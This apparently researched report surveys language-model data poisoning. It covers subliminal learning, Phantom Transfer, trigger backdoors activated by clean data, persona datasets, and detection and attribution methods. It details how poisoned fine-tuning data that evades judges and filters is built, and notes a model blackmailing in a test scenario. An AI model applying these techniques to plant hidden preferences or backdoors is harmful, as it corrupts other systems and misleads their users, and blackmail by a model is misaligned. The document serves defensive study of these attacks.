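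These audits matter for security even though none of them looked for poisoned data. People have a stronger legal reason to preserve the licence than any other part of the record, so if licences go missing this often, collection times and script versions are probably lost at least as often.

Fully open models have much better records, but even these have gaps. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) scored the documentation of 41 model releases on 24 points about pretraining. The 14 most open releases scored 14 to 18, and the 27 with little more than open weights scored 1 to 10. Newer releases were often worse documented than their predecessors, with the score falling in 11 of 24 comparisons between successive releases and rising in six. Meta listed the sources of the first Llama's training data and the share of each, but has not published an equivalent list for later versions. Olmo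 3 scored the same as Olmo 2, but lost the point for documenting which other models it depends on.

A record may also exist where users don't look. *ES-Trace* (2026) reports that the documentation of Ai2's instruction-tuned Olmo 2, 3 and 3.1 models directly lists only post-training datasets. Users have to follow links back to the base model to find the pretraining data. An automated check that reads only the instruction-tuned model's page would miss nearly all of the model's training text.

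### What official guidance and law require

The official document that deals most directly with poisoning is voluntary guidance on AI data security, published in May 2025 by the US National Security Agency, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It covers risks in the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and data that becomes less accurate over time. The agencies give organisations sound advice against tampering, which is to track where their data came from in a signed log that nobody can rewrite, check hashes when they store or move data, and digitally sign changes.

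The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, to publish a summary of their training content using a template that the European Commission released in July 2025. CADE explains in *EU issues guidance on public summaries of AI training data* that the summary covers the types and amounts of data, the sources (including public datasets, scraped websites and user data) and any synthetic data. Companies must also describe how they respected copyright holders' objections and removed illegal content. The Commission wants a narrative rather than technical detail, to protect trade secrets.

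The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents and corrections, and to impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that the recent law postponing other parts of the AI Act left these powers in place. But according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, the Commission will not audit the content.

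California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to generative AI systems made available since January 2022. Developers must post a high-level summary of their training data that covers 12 topics, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026). The topics include where the data came from, when the developer collected it, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, sued to overturn the law as unconstitutional. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law during the case because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). xAI appealed, and in July CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law, said in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that the appeals court would probably rule later in the year.

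Both laws mainly serve copyright and public transparency. General summaries don't let anyone check a file or find a planted document. They can help security indirectly if researchers discover poison in a well-known public dataset, because they may show which companies trained on it. But they may not show which version each company used, and that could determine whether its model is affected.

### The anonymous author

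Suppose the cooking team keeps a complete and accurate record. One of the questions comes from the prankster with the copper saucepan, who has opened a forum account under an invented name. The record correctly lists the thread, username, time and script version, and every hash matches. The team can vouch that it copied the text from that address at that time, but it can't tell from the record that the question is part of a prank.

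Signed forum posts wouldn't solve this, because a signature would link the post to a key or an account, and the prankster can create as many of those as they like. Even a verified author may be dishonest. Often it isn't clear who the author is. Lee and colleagues found image owners so hard to trace that they treated whoever had put an image on a web page as its owner.

A builder can instead judge the website, for example by accepting only forums with active moderators. This should keep out some bad material, but it misses text that has spread to unrelated sites, such as most of the Chinese state-scripted text in CulturaX.

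Wikipedia's public history lists every edit with its time and the account or network address behind it, which is more provenance than almost any other website offers. These records can't keep a well-timed malicious edit out of a snapshot, but once somebody has recognised the edit, a dataset builder can use them to find the account's other edits and remove those too.

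## Poisoned datasets in which every record looks harmless

A careful reader could find the prankster's answers in the poisoned cookbook because cinnamon in fish soup looks wrong, regardless of the provenance record. Data audits depend on such clues. But since 2025, researchers have built fine-tuning datasets in which every record is a sensible answer, a true statement or a plain list of numbers, yet a model trained on the whole set picks up a behaviour that no single record shows. A model wrote the records in most of these datasets, which is now a normal way to produce post-training data.

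### Preferences passed on through number lists

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, summarise the best-known experiment:

1. The researchers gave a model a system prompt, the standing instructions that it reads before a conversation. The prompt told the model, which served as the teacher, to love owls.
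2. The teacher wrote sequences of numbers.
3. The researchers discarded any output that referred to owls.
4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining numbers and asked it to name its favourite animal.

The student model chose owls 48 percentage points more often than before training. Code and worked maths problems also transmitted such preferences, and a teacher model passed on broadly malicious behaviour through lists of numbers.

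The effect normally requires teacher and student to start from the same model. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested this with letter counting in *Beyond Owls*. They trained a Qwen model on the task, had it answer 11,000 unrelated questions and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the answers. In the best set-up, the copy's letter-counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. Nemotron, a model from another family, scored 9.8% before training on Qwen's answers and 9.5% after, although it reached 80.9% when the team taught it the task directly.

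*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. The system prompt shifts the teacher's internal activity in a certain direction, which slightly changes which numbers it writes. A copy of the same model can imitate those numbers by learning the same shift, which also makes it favour owls. In a model with different weights, the numbers would have no such connection to owls. This explanation is probably incomplete, because Dubiński and colleagues could not fully reproduce the counting skill with a single such shift.

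The signal seems to lie largely in how often each number appears. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that new lists, drawn at random from the teacher's number frequencies, kept between 40% and 92% of the effect in small Pythia models. An auditor who reads one list at a time cannot see this kind of bias.

Gisler and colleagues found the effect in ordinary prose too. They instructed a teacher model to love a certain animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. A second model discarded unfaithful paraphrases. After training on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases, the student named dolphins 19 points more often than the student of a neutral teacher. The difference was 11 points for eagles and under 4 for owls, wolves and elephants. When the original sentences insulted dolphins, the difference was still 18 points. A filter that checks meaning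 has little to detect, because the teacher only reworded sentences the researchers supplied.

Subliminal learning can also pass on a backdoor. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then had it write number lists containing no names or French. After training on 90,000 lists, the students answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and to none of the others. However, these students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which a published dataset normally doesn't include. When the team used only the text, they needed 4.5 million lists, and the rate peaked at 17.0% before falling to 8.5%.

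Researchers dispute how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it results from LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes a model's weights and trains a small add-on. In their tests on open-weights models, animal preferences transferred only with add-ons of certain sizes and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. The system prompt also mattered. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the system prompt it had trained with, but only 12.9% without it, not far above the original model's 8.9%. Nief and colleagues could not examine OpenAI's fine-tuning service, where the effect is reliable, because OpenAI does not publish its method.

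### Phantom Transfer

An attacker who publishes a dataset can't choose which models other people will train on it, so the need for a shared starting model is an obstacle. Draganov, Dur and colleagues found a way around it in *Phantom Transfer* (first released in February 2026 and since revised).

Researchers had Google's Gemma 3, with 12 billion parameters, write new answers to the 52,000 Alpaca questions. In the system prompt, they instructed it to favour one of four targets (Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom) and to keep its answers short. They then removed every answer that matched one of about 100 patterns for the target or in which a judge model detected the slightest approval of it. The remaining answers looked like a harmless dataset for teaching brevity. For example, when asked to explain what an API is, Gemma wrote "A software intermediary."

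The team fine-tuned models from several families on these answers and asked each one 50 versions of a question about its favourite leader, religion or country. Students trained on clean answers almost never named the target. The others often did:

| Student | Named Reagan | Named Catholicism |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 64% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 78% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen3 14B | 96% | 12% |
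| Gemma 4 12B | 6% | 38% |

The last three students trained on smaller sets of 20,000 answers, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Even so, the attacker clearly can't predict the result well. Qwen3 named Reagan nearly every time but rarely named Catholicism. In a separate test with 30 public figures and three sizes of Gemma 3, the attack worked for more of the figures as the models got larger.

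Draganov and colleagues tested 11 defences that work on the data, and none reliably stopped the attack. One of them, removing a random tenth of the answers, was really a control, and the figures above for the two GPT models come from it. The others included statistical filters and a judge model given the target and an exact description of how the attack worked. It flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned answers. After the team removed the flagged answers, GPT-4.1 still named Reagan 64% of the time and Catholicism 66%.

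The judge's failure is less surprising given that the team had already used the same model, GPT-5.1-mini, to clean the dataset, removing most of what it could recognise. A defender with a better judge than the attacker's might find more. Other researchers have since developed ways to locate the poison.

Paraphrasing every answer with another model helped more than the paper suggests when it calls the reductions marginal. In GPT-4.1 mini, it cut the rate for Reagan from 78% to 24% and for Stalin from 59% to 22%. But the rate for the United Kingdom rose from 36% to 52%, so a defender could not rely on paraphrasing. Another defence used a classifier trained on examples of the actual poison, which no real defender would have. It eliminated the preference for Stalin but left the other three largely in place.

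The attack works across model families, so shared weights can't explain it. Draganov and colleagues suspect that all language models learn similar associations from their pretraining text. Some answers that the informed judge removed from the British dataset fit this explanation. One answer, a list of things people forget when planning a party, included "bin liners", which an American would call trash bags. Faint cues like this could add up across thousands of answers, though the team has not identified the features responsible.

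Every example in the main datasets was poisoned. When the team mixed in clean answers, the attack's success depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. A set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean answers worked as well as one with 4,000 and 6,000. Simple backdoors differ, since Souly and colleagues found that they need a nearly constant number of poisoned examples whatever the size of the dataset. An outsider who gets a few hundred records into somebody else's collection would therefore probably achieve little, but someone who publishes a complete fine-tuning dataset can poison all of it.

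A version of the attack that used a trigger worked when half of the dataset was clean. Student models named Catholicism more often when the question mentioned a certain US president, and this version was harder to detect in audits of the trained models than the version without a trigger.

### How clean data can activate the poison

Mixing in clean data lowers the poisoned share of a dataset, which works against attacks that instil simple preferences. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, November 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which subliminal learning nearly vanished once a quarter of the data came from a neutral teacher. The paper's own experiments show that clean data can strengthen a backdoor.

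They instructed a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters to answer only in German, then had it continue 5,000 number lists for a user with a particular first name. The lists contained no German. A student model trained on them never answered in German, even when a question mentioned the name. They then added 100,000 lists that the same Qwen model had written for other users without the German instruction. A student trained on the combined lists answered in German for 72.0% of ordinary questions that mentioned the name, and for none of those that didn't.

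The extra training time doesn't explain this, because the student still gave no German answers when it trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for just as many steps. With the dataset fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate was 0% when no lists were poisoned, 58.7% when 30% were, and 0% again when all of them were.

The effect also occurs without a teacher. Earlier work found that a model fine-tuned on outdated bird names may start answering like someone from the 19th century. Clarke and colleagues put a trigger name in front of 600 requests that were answered with outdated bird names. The model trained on them showed the 19th-century persona in 8.1% of its answers to prompts with the trigger name. Adding 20,000 requests that began with other names and were answered with current bird names raised the rate to 71.9%, although the team found that the model judging the answers was lenient. A small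 image classifier also learned a backdoor much better once the team added correctly labelled pictures of the same kind.

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a regression model. A poisoned list has two features, the task (continuing numbers) and the trigger (the name). Let *u* measure how strongly the student associates German with the task, and *v* how strongly it associates German with the name. Training on poisoned lists pushes *u* + *v* towards 1. Clean lists have the task but not the name, so they push *u* towards 0. Fine-tuning also tends to keep the student close to the original model, which acts as a penalty on both numbers. With *p* poisoned and *n* clean lists, the student minimises

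*p*(1 − *u* − *v*)² + *nu*² + *au*² + *cv*²

where *a* and *c* set the strength of the two penalties. The model assumes that *c* is much larger than *a*, because the task shapes the whole exchange while the name is a small detail, so the student can learn about the task with a smaller change. At the minimum, *p*(1 − *u* − *v*) equals both *cv* and (*a* + *n*)*u*. Solving for *v* gives

*v* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*p* + *c*/(*a* + *n*))

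An ordinary question may contain the name but doesn't ask for numbers, so only *v* matters for the answer. With *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, the values that Clarke and colleagues use for illustration, the formula gives the following results:

| Poisoned lists | Clean lists | *v* | German answers in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 3% | 0% |
| 100,000 | 0 | 3% | at most 4.0% |
| 9,000 | 21,000 | 81% | 58.7% |
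| 5,000 | 100,000 | 76% | 72.0% |

Without clean lists, *c*/(*a* + *n*) is 30, and the student attributes nearly all the German to the task. The clean lists rule out that explanation, leaving only the name. The exact percentages mean little because they depend on constants chosen for illustration, but the formula captures the pattern. As *n* grows, *v* approaches 1 / (1 + *c*/*p*), which depends on the number of poisoned examples, not their share. Souly and colleagues' pretraining results follow the same pattern, with data that was always almost entirely clean.

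The formula also wrongly predicts that poisoned lists alone can never teach a model a backdoor. A Gemma model learned the German backdoor from about 50,000 of them, with no clean data.

The poison works only if some of the clean data resembles it. When the team replaced all the clean number lists with Alpaca questions and answers, the student gave no German answers. When they replaced only half, the rate of German answers fell from 33.6% to 28.4% with one version of the Alpaca answers and to 10.4% with another. So a developer can't count on unrelated data to cancel the effect if the mixture also contains similar data.

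If a developer tested each new dataset by fine-tuning a small model on it and looking for strange behaviour, both the 5,000 poisoned lists and the 100,000 clean ones would pass. The backdoor would appear only once the developer combined them, and people routinely merge fine-tuning datasets. To find it, the developer would have to test a model trained on the final mixture and try the right name. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that identify a source, such as distinctive templates, before merging datasets, but they have not tested this.

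This can happen without an attacker. Some developers train one student model on the outputs of several specialised teachers. If the teacher for medical questions has an unwanted trait, the other teachers' answers could serve as the clean data, and the student might show the trait only on medical questions.

All of these results come from fine-tuning small models on data the researchers constructed, and they did not test pretraining. The results weaken the claim that subliminal learning is purely a product of LoRA, because the German backdoor also appeared in Gemma when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights. In most of those runs, however, the backdoor disappeared as training continued.

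### Innocent facts that combine

Another kind of dataset describes a person without naming them. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) uses one from earlier research, with 90 questions and answers that match details of Adolf Hitler's biography, such as his favourite composer. Many people could have given any one of these answers, but after fine-tuning on all 90, GPT-4.1 takes on Hitler's persona. Clarke and colleagues report that when the dataset's creators mixed such examples with 3,000 ordinary ones, the persona appeared only when the prompt contained a trigger.

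In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) got a large Llama model to adopt the personas of historical figures without further training, by putting up to 32 biographical facts about a figure in its prompt. None of the facts named the figure, and the model adopted the persona more fully as the number of facts grew. For this to work, the model must already have learned from its pretraining text whom the facts describe.

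Such a dataset is easier to detect than Phantom Transfer if the auditor considers the records together and has some idea what to look for. Draganov and colleagues' informed judge flagged every Hitler example, but a real auditor would not know which of countless people a set of facts might describe.

A narrow dataset can also shift a model's views by accident. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) describes two datasets made by having a model answer 200 economics questions in dry academic prose, once from a right-leaning position and once from a left-leaning one. The answers were factually defensible, mentioned no parties or politicians, and passed OpenAI's screening of fine-tuning data. GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on either set moved in that set's political direction on most other topics, including criminal justice and the environment, but its score on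 a maths test barely changed. Fine-tuning on just 50 answers giving workplace advice had a similar effect, and mixing in generic data did not remove it.

Graham and colleagues also report extreme statements, but these are weaker evidence of a new ideology than the shifts on other topics, which followed the direction of the training data. The right-leaning model's extremity score rose from 0.09 to 0.28 on questions meant to draw out hard-right views, and by about as much, from 0.11 to 0.31, on questions meant to draw out hard-left views. Part of the change may therefore be a general loss of caution.

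### Traits inherited from a teacher

Developers have similar problems with data that nobody has poisoned. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (2026) reports that deleting supervised fine-tuning examples with an unwanted trait often fails to remove the trait from the model. This matters for Google's Gemini models because most of their safety-relevant traits come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning, according to a companion post, *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*.

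To trace where such traits come from, the team fine-tuned the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 questions from the open post-training data of Olmo 3. They kept the questions fixed and changed which model wrote the answers. Two traits, doubting that the year was really 2026 and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test scenario, depended mainly on that choice. Both remained when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, but not when the team used the answers published with Olmo's data, which came from two other models.

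The team then looked for the answers responsible. In 734 of the 10,000 cases, an answer mentioned a date. They tried three changes:

| Answers that mention a date | All other answers | Confusion about the date |
|---|---|---|
| By Gemini | From Olmo's data | Appears |
| From Olmo's data | By Gemini | Disappears |
| Deleted, with their questions | By Gemini | Hardly changes |

Blackmail followed the same pattern with the 540 questions that led to role-play. Swapping the answers to about 5% of the questions removed the behaviour, but deleting those questions did not.

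Google DeepMind offers two tentative explanations. The remaining answers may contain milder forms of the behaviour that a filter doesn't recognise. Or the student may generalise from them to the kind of assistant that would write such text, and adopt that assistant's other behaviours too. Under either explanation, replacing an answer gives the student an example of different behaviour, while deleting it leaves the student to learn from the remaining answers. Ordinary subliminal learning fits the results less well, because the teacher and student started from different weights and the student blackmailed more often than the teacher.

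The post is an informal report on one model family. A third trait, expressing distress when a user keeps saying that an answer is wrong, depended more on the questions than on the teacher. Still, this evidence comes closest to a real developer's training process, and nobody had planted the traits it describes.

The identity of the teacher therefore matters for security when a model writes an open dataset. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking the source of the data and testing the teacher itself for unwanted traits. Users can't test the teacher for the datasets that credit only "ChatGPT", or for Alpaca, whose teacher OpenAI has withdrawn. Even the exact model name isn't enough, because the owl-loving teacher was an ordinary model with an unusual system prompt. The provenance record also needs to include the prompt, and users have to trust that it is the real one.

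An attacker may be able to poison a dataset just by choosing which existing records to include, without using a teacher model to write new ones. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that gives a model a biased prompt, has the model score existing examples, and keeps those that agree best with the bias. Honest people could have written every record in the resulting dataset, and each record's provenance could be accurate. To check how the records were chosen, a user needs the original pool and the selection code.

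Google DeepMind's results suggest another precaution, which is to keep a dataset's questions and have a trusted model write new answers. This goes further than paraphrasing, because the new answers aren't based on the old ones. It would not remove a trigger or bias in the questions, and a model trained on the new answers may inherit the trusted model's traits instead.

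## Searching a dataset for poison

A developer who wants to use a dataset as it is, without having a trusted model rewrite the answers, has to find any poisoned records in it. The simplest way is to read a random sample. If *k* of the *N* documents are poisoned and a reviewer reads *n* of them, the chance that the sample includes at least one poisoned document is

1 − (1 − *k*/*N*)^*n*

In one experiment, 250 poisoned documents were enough to give models a backdoor that made them output gibberish. If an attacker hid that many in a dataset of one billion documents, a reviewer who read a million would have a 22% chance of coming across one. At one document a minute, the reading would take about eight working years. For a 95% chance, the reviewer would have to read about 12 million documents, which would take about 100 working years.

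The reviewer also has to recognise the poisoned document. If they would notice only one in ten poisoned documents, the 22% chance falls to about 2.5%. Even if a million documents all turn out to be harmless, the reviewer can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about three in a million are poisoned, which leaves room for 3,000 in the whole dataset.

Sampling works much better on fine-tuning datasets because they are small. The German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo needed at least 50 poisoned examples in a dataset of 10,000. A random sample of 500 examples would include at least one of them 92% of the time, and a reviewer could read that many in a day or so. A German answer to an English question is easy to notice.

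### Searches, filters and judges

Programs can check every document. For a text search, a program first builds an index of where each word or phrase occurs, so it can look up a phrase without rereading the whole dataset. Searching this way is fast and exact, but the auditor has to know what to look for. DFRLab could search Common Crawl for Pravda articles because it knew the website, but an auditor who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger can't search for it.

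One way around this is to look for words that are more common than they should be. Draganov and colleagues tested a filter that divides each word's count in the suspect dataset by its count in a trusted one. If "saucepan" appears 40 times in one cookbook and twice in another of the same size, the ratio is 20, and the filter may flag the recipes that contain it. On a standard backdoor dataset with a made-up word as the trigger, the filter caught every poisoned record and flagged no clean ones. But it caught nothing in a dataset that used Israeli dishes to plant a behaviour, even when a stronger version of the filter had a clean dataset tailored to the attack for comparison. The filter would also work poorly on web-scale data, where a word that occurs in only 250 documents is one of millions of rare names and misspellings.

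In the experiment by Graf and colleagues, the rules and quality filters that builders already use removed pages with and without planted comments at similar rates, so they are a poor substitute for a search for poison. Filtering forces the attacker to post more comments, but it doesn't show the builder which of the remaining pages are poisoned.

A language-model judge reads each record and flags any that look suspicious. This can work very well if the judge is told what to look for. When Draganov and colleagues described the attack to the judge, it flagged every poisoned record in the Israeli dishes dataset and no clean ones, much as it had with the Hitler biography. They also tested two attacks that hid a code in the wording of harmless quiz answers. In each test, a judge given the codebook flagged all 1,035 coded answers and none of the 1,035 ordinary ones.

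A real auditor rarely has a description of the attack. In a more realistic version, the judge read 1,000 records, listed suspicious themes, and removed every record that matched one. This still caught all the records with the made-up word, but it also flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset. The method would probably fail on a dataset of a billion documents with 250 poisoned ones, because the first 1,000 documents the judge reads would have a 0.025% chance of including any poison.

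At the same rate of false alarms, the judge would flag 78 million harmless documents in a billion. Nobody could check them all by hand, but a developer can delete them. Losing 7.8% of a web dataset is a small loss compared with what the ordinary filters discard, though it matters more if the deleted documents are the only ones on some subject. For a developer who only wants to remove poison, the judge's misses matter more than its false alarms. If it catches 90% of poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 to remain in the dataset has to plant 2,500, which is harder but may still be possible.

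The available computation limits how good the judge can be. Running a model over a text takes about a third of the computation needed to train it on the same text, so a judge as large as the new model would add about a third to the computation for training. A much smaller judge will probably miss more poison.

### Records that stand out

Outlier detection can search for poison without a description of the attack. A program turns each record into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that similar texts have similar lists, and looks for records far from the rest. Activation clustering sorts records into groups and treats an unusually small or separate group as suspect. Spectral signatures finds the direction in which the embeddings vary most and flags the records furthest along it. Isolation forest repeatedly splits the records at random and flags those that end up alone after only a few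 splits, as outliers tend to.

These methods all assume that poisoned records look different from clean ones in the embedding. Phantom Transfer evaded all four such detectors that Draganov and colleagues tried.

An embedding mostly reflects what a text is about. A gradient shows what the text would teach the model, because it says how each weight would have to change for the model to predict the text better. *GradSentry* (2026) describes a filter for fine-tuning data that works in four steps:

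1. Compute each example's gradient for the model's output layer, which gives a large table of numbers.
2. Break the table down into simple patterns and measure the strength of each one.
3. Compute the entropy of these strengths, which is high if many patterns are about equally strong and low if a few dominate.
4. Plot how common each entropy value is, and discard the examples above the dip between the two peaks.

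Four equally strong patterns, for instance, give an entropy of 2 bits. If one pattern accounts for 97% of the total strength and three others for 1% each, the entropy is 0.24 bits. Poisoned examples tended to have higher entropy than clean ones.

*GradSentry* also tested an attacker who knew exactly how the filter worked and tried to make the poisoned examples resemble complicated clean ones. The filter caught every poisoned example in three question-answering datasets, and the attack success rate fell from at least 66% to zero. But in one dataset, more than 40% of the flagged examples were clean. The attacker had to keep the original trigger and target answer, so the test doesn't cover an attack like Phantom Transfer, which can work without either.

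The details of a gradient method matter a great deal. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026), researchers poisoned about a tenth of the fine-tuning data for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. They then compared simple ways of choosing a tenth of the records to remove:

| How they chose records to remove | Share of the poison removed | Attack success rate after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 10.5% | 81% |
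| Largest gradients | 8.5% | 81% |
| Similarity of the model's internal activity | 48.7% | 57% |
| Perfect knowledge of the poison | 100% | 5% |

Choosing the records with the largest gradients was no better than choosing at random. Choosing by similarity found about half of the poisoned records, but about a fifth of the records removed were harmless ones that contained the trigger. After retraining, the attack success rate varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 41 percentage points. A developer who removes half of the poisoned records therefore can't assume that the attack will succeed half as often.

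### Tracing a behaviour to its examples

Training-data attribution estimates how a model would have behaved if certain examples had been missing from its training data. Exact answers would require retraining the model without each possible combination of examples. According to EleutherAI's *Bergson*, the guide to a software library for attribution, this would take 2^*N* training runs for a dataset of *N* items, which is over a billion runs for 30 items.

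A tiny model shows how to avoid most of this work. Suppose its only weight is its estimate of how many grams of cinnamon a cake needs. The estimate starts at 0, and each training recipe moves it halfway towards the amount in that recipe. An honest recipe with 2 grams moves the estimate to 1, and then the prankster's recipe with 10 grams moves it to 5.5.

Now give each recipe an adjustable importance, *a* for the honest one and *b* for the prankster's, which multiplies the size of its step. After both steps, the estimate is

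*a* + 5*b* − *ab*/2

In the original run, both *a* and *b* are 1. Calculus gives the sensitivity of the result to each recipe, which is 0.5 for the honest one and 4.5 for the prankster's. These sensitivities correctly predict an estimate of 5 without the honest recipe and 1 without the prankster's. If both are removed, the sum predicts a drop of 5, but the estimate falls by 5.5 because the recipes affect each other's steps. Similar errors can add up when an auditor removes many examples from a real model's training data.

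MAGIC, one of the most accurate attribution methods, applies the same idea to language models. According to Bergson's *MAGIC Attribution*, the software first trains the model and saves a copy at every step. It then measures a chosen behaviour in the finished model, computes how that behaviour depends on the final weights, and works backwards through the saved steps to calculate each example's contribution. EleutherAI estimates that this takes the equivalent of three to five training runs. In well-behaved settings, the results have a correlation above 0.9 with the actual effects of removing groups of examples and retraining.

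Attribution is more useful for investigating a known problem than for discovering one. The auditor must first measure the unwanted behaviour, which isn't possible for a backdoor with an unknown trigger. Even when the behaviour is known, single examples may seem unimportant. If 250 poisoned documents are more than a backdoor needs, removing any one of them changes almost nothing. *When AI art has no author* (2026), a WebWire press release about work at MIT, similarly reports that with image generators trained on large datasets, researchers could often remove any single image, or even every image by one artist, without changing a given output.

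It is less clear how well the methods that need less compute work on pretraining data. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tested influence functions, which estimate the effect of an example without retraining. On average, the functions found relevant training data, but the type and share of relevant examples varied with the phenomenon, model size and method.

Outsiders also often lack the records that attribution needs. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2025) considers an auditor who has only the finished model, and proposes training it a little further to observe how sensitive it is to different examples. This measures how the finished model reacts to an example, which isn't quite the same as how the example affected the original training. A fully open model with saved checkpoints, such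 as Pythia, gives an auditor more of these records.

A developer can also prepare before training to trace a model's answers to their sources. In *DEBUGLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter models to name the source of an answer when a prompt starts with a special code. They labelled each training example to show which of five datasets it came from. The models named the right dataset for about 96% of test questions. A separate 1-billion-parameter classifier did slightly better, at about 98%, but it failed when the answers were single letters, while the 8-billion-parameter models still did well.

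Those five datasets were different, including medical conversations, questions about fictional authors and questions about dangerous knowledge, so telling them apart is easier than telling a poisoned file of recipes from a clean one. Mo and colleagues label whole datasets rather than single examples because they think that complex behaviour usually comes from many examples together. If the tags point to a file of 100,000 recipes, the developer can stop using the file but still won't know which recipes caused the problem.

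### GhostBusters

In November 2026, *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda) used the datasets from Phantom Transfer to test whether better tools could find poison that judges miss. The paper's GradDiff method identifies a hidden preference without any information about its target. The results below come from Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), a summary written by an AI model, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

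The dataset had 4,000 poisoned answers, each with a clean version of the same answer for comparison. Gemma 3, with 12 billion parameters, was both teacher and student. From the gradients, GradDiff produced labels for what the poisoned data was teaching the model:

| Hidden preference | Label from GradDiff |
|---|---|
| The United Kingdom | British spelling |
| Catholicism | Devotional language |
| Ronald Reagan | US politics |
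| Stalin | Soviet history |

None of the labels names the target exactly, but an auditor could tell from each one where to look. A competing method that compared the model's internal activity instead of its gradients gave less clear labels. This suggests that individual answers can look harmless even when the changes they make to a model have a recognisable theme.

The researchers then used their knowledge of the target to find the most harmful answers. They replaced 1% of the poisoned answers, about 40 of the 4,000, with the clean versions and trained the model again. Before that, the model had named the target 63% of the time:

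| How they chose the 1% | Rate after replacement |
|---|---|
| At random | 61% |
| Language-model judge | 54% |
| MAGIC | 37% |
| SwapMagic, a new version of MAGIC | 31% |

Changing a very small part of the data therefore removed half of the effect. This is surprising because the attack's signal seems to be spread thinly over thousands of answers, and it makes removing the poison look more practical than the failure of ordinary filters suggests. Replacing answers generally worked better than deleting them, as Google DeepMind had also found with unwanted traits in Gemini's training data. But replacing random answers also helped a little, so some of the benefit comes from the added clean data.

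An attacker could also use SwapMagic to choose which records to poison. The researchers replaced half of the answers in a clean dataset with poisoned ones. When SwapMagic chose which answers to replace, the rate was 66%, slightly higher than with the fully poisoned dataset. Replacing randomly chosen answers had no effect.

The main obstacle is cost. MAGIC costs as much as three to five training runs, so tracing one behaviour through a model such as Olmo 3 Think, which cost about $2.75 million to train, would cost roughly $8 million to $14 million. The method may be affordable for a small fine-tuning dataset. The test was also unusually easy because it used a clean version of each poisoned answer, which a real auditor wouldn't have. Early experiments in more realistic settings failed. *GhostBusters* shows that the information needed to find the poison exists, but developers can't yet use the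 method on every new dataset.

*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes another way to reveal a hidden trait. An auditor fine-tunes a model on several datasets and records how each one changes the weights. A trait that all the datasets share should push the weights in the same direction each time, while the effects of their different subjects should vary. If Δ̄ is the average change and *S* measures how much the changes differ between datasets, the estimated direction of the trait is

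*u* = *S*⁻¹Δ̄

In a simplified case where the weights vary independently, this divides each weight's average change by its variance, so small but consistent changes can score higher than larger, more variable ones. A weight that changes by 0.5 on average with a variance of 1 scores 0.5, while one that changes by 0.2 on average with a variance of 0.01 scores 20.

The auditor then exaggerates the change in that direction, which makes the model mention the trait even in answers to unrelated questions. A different setting removes the trait. The auditor doesn't need to guess the trait in advance. But the method needs several datasets that carry the same trait, such as a teacher's answers on different subjects, so it may not help with a single poisoned file from an unknown author.

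### A backdoor can be an ordinary feature

Searching a dataset for poison requires assumptions about the attack, however good the tools are. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that without such assumptions, nobody can tell a backdoor from an ordinary feature of the data.

In one experiment with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, researchers pasted hats onto pictures of cats and left the correct label, "cat", unchanged. A model trained on these pictures then tended to label pictures of other things "cat" when the researchers added a hat. The hat works as a trigger, but the altered training pictures are all correctly labelled, and the collection could easily have included cats in hats anyway.

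An attacker may not have to change the data. Training on ImageNet's pictures of tennis balls makes a model so sensitive to the balls that adding a small one to another picture can change the model's prediction to "tennis ball". This effect meets most definitions of a backdoor, although nobody planted it.

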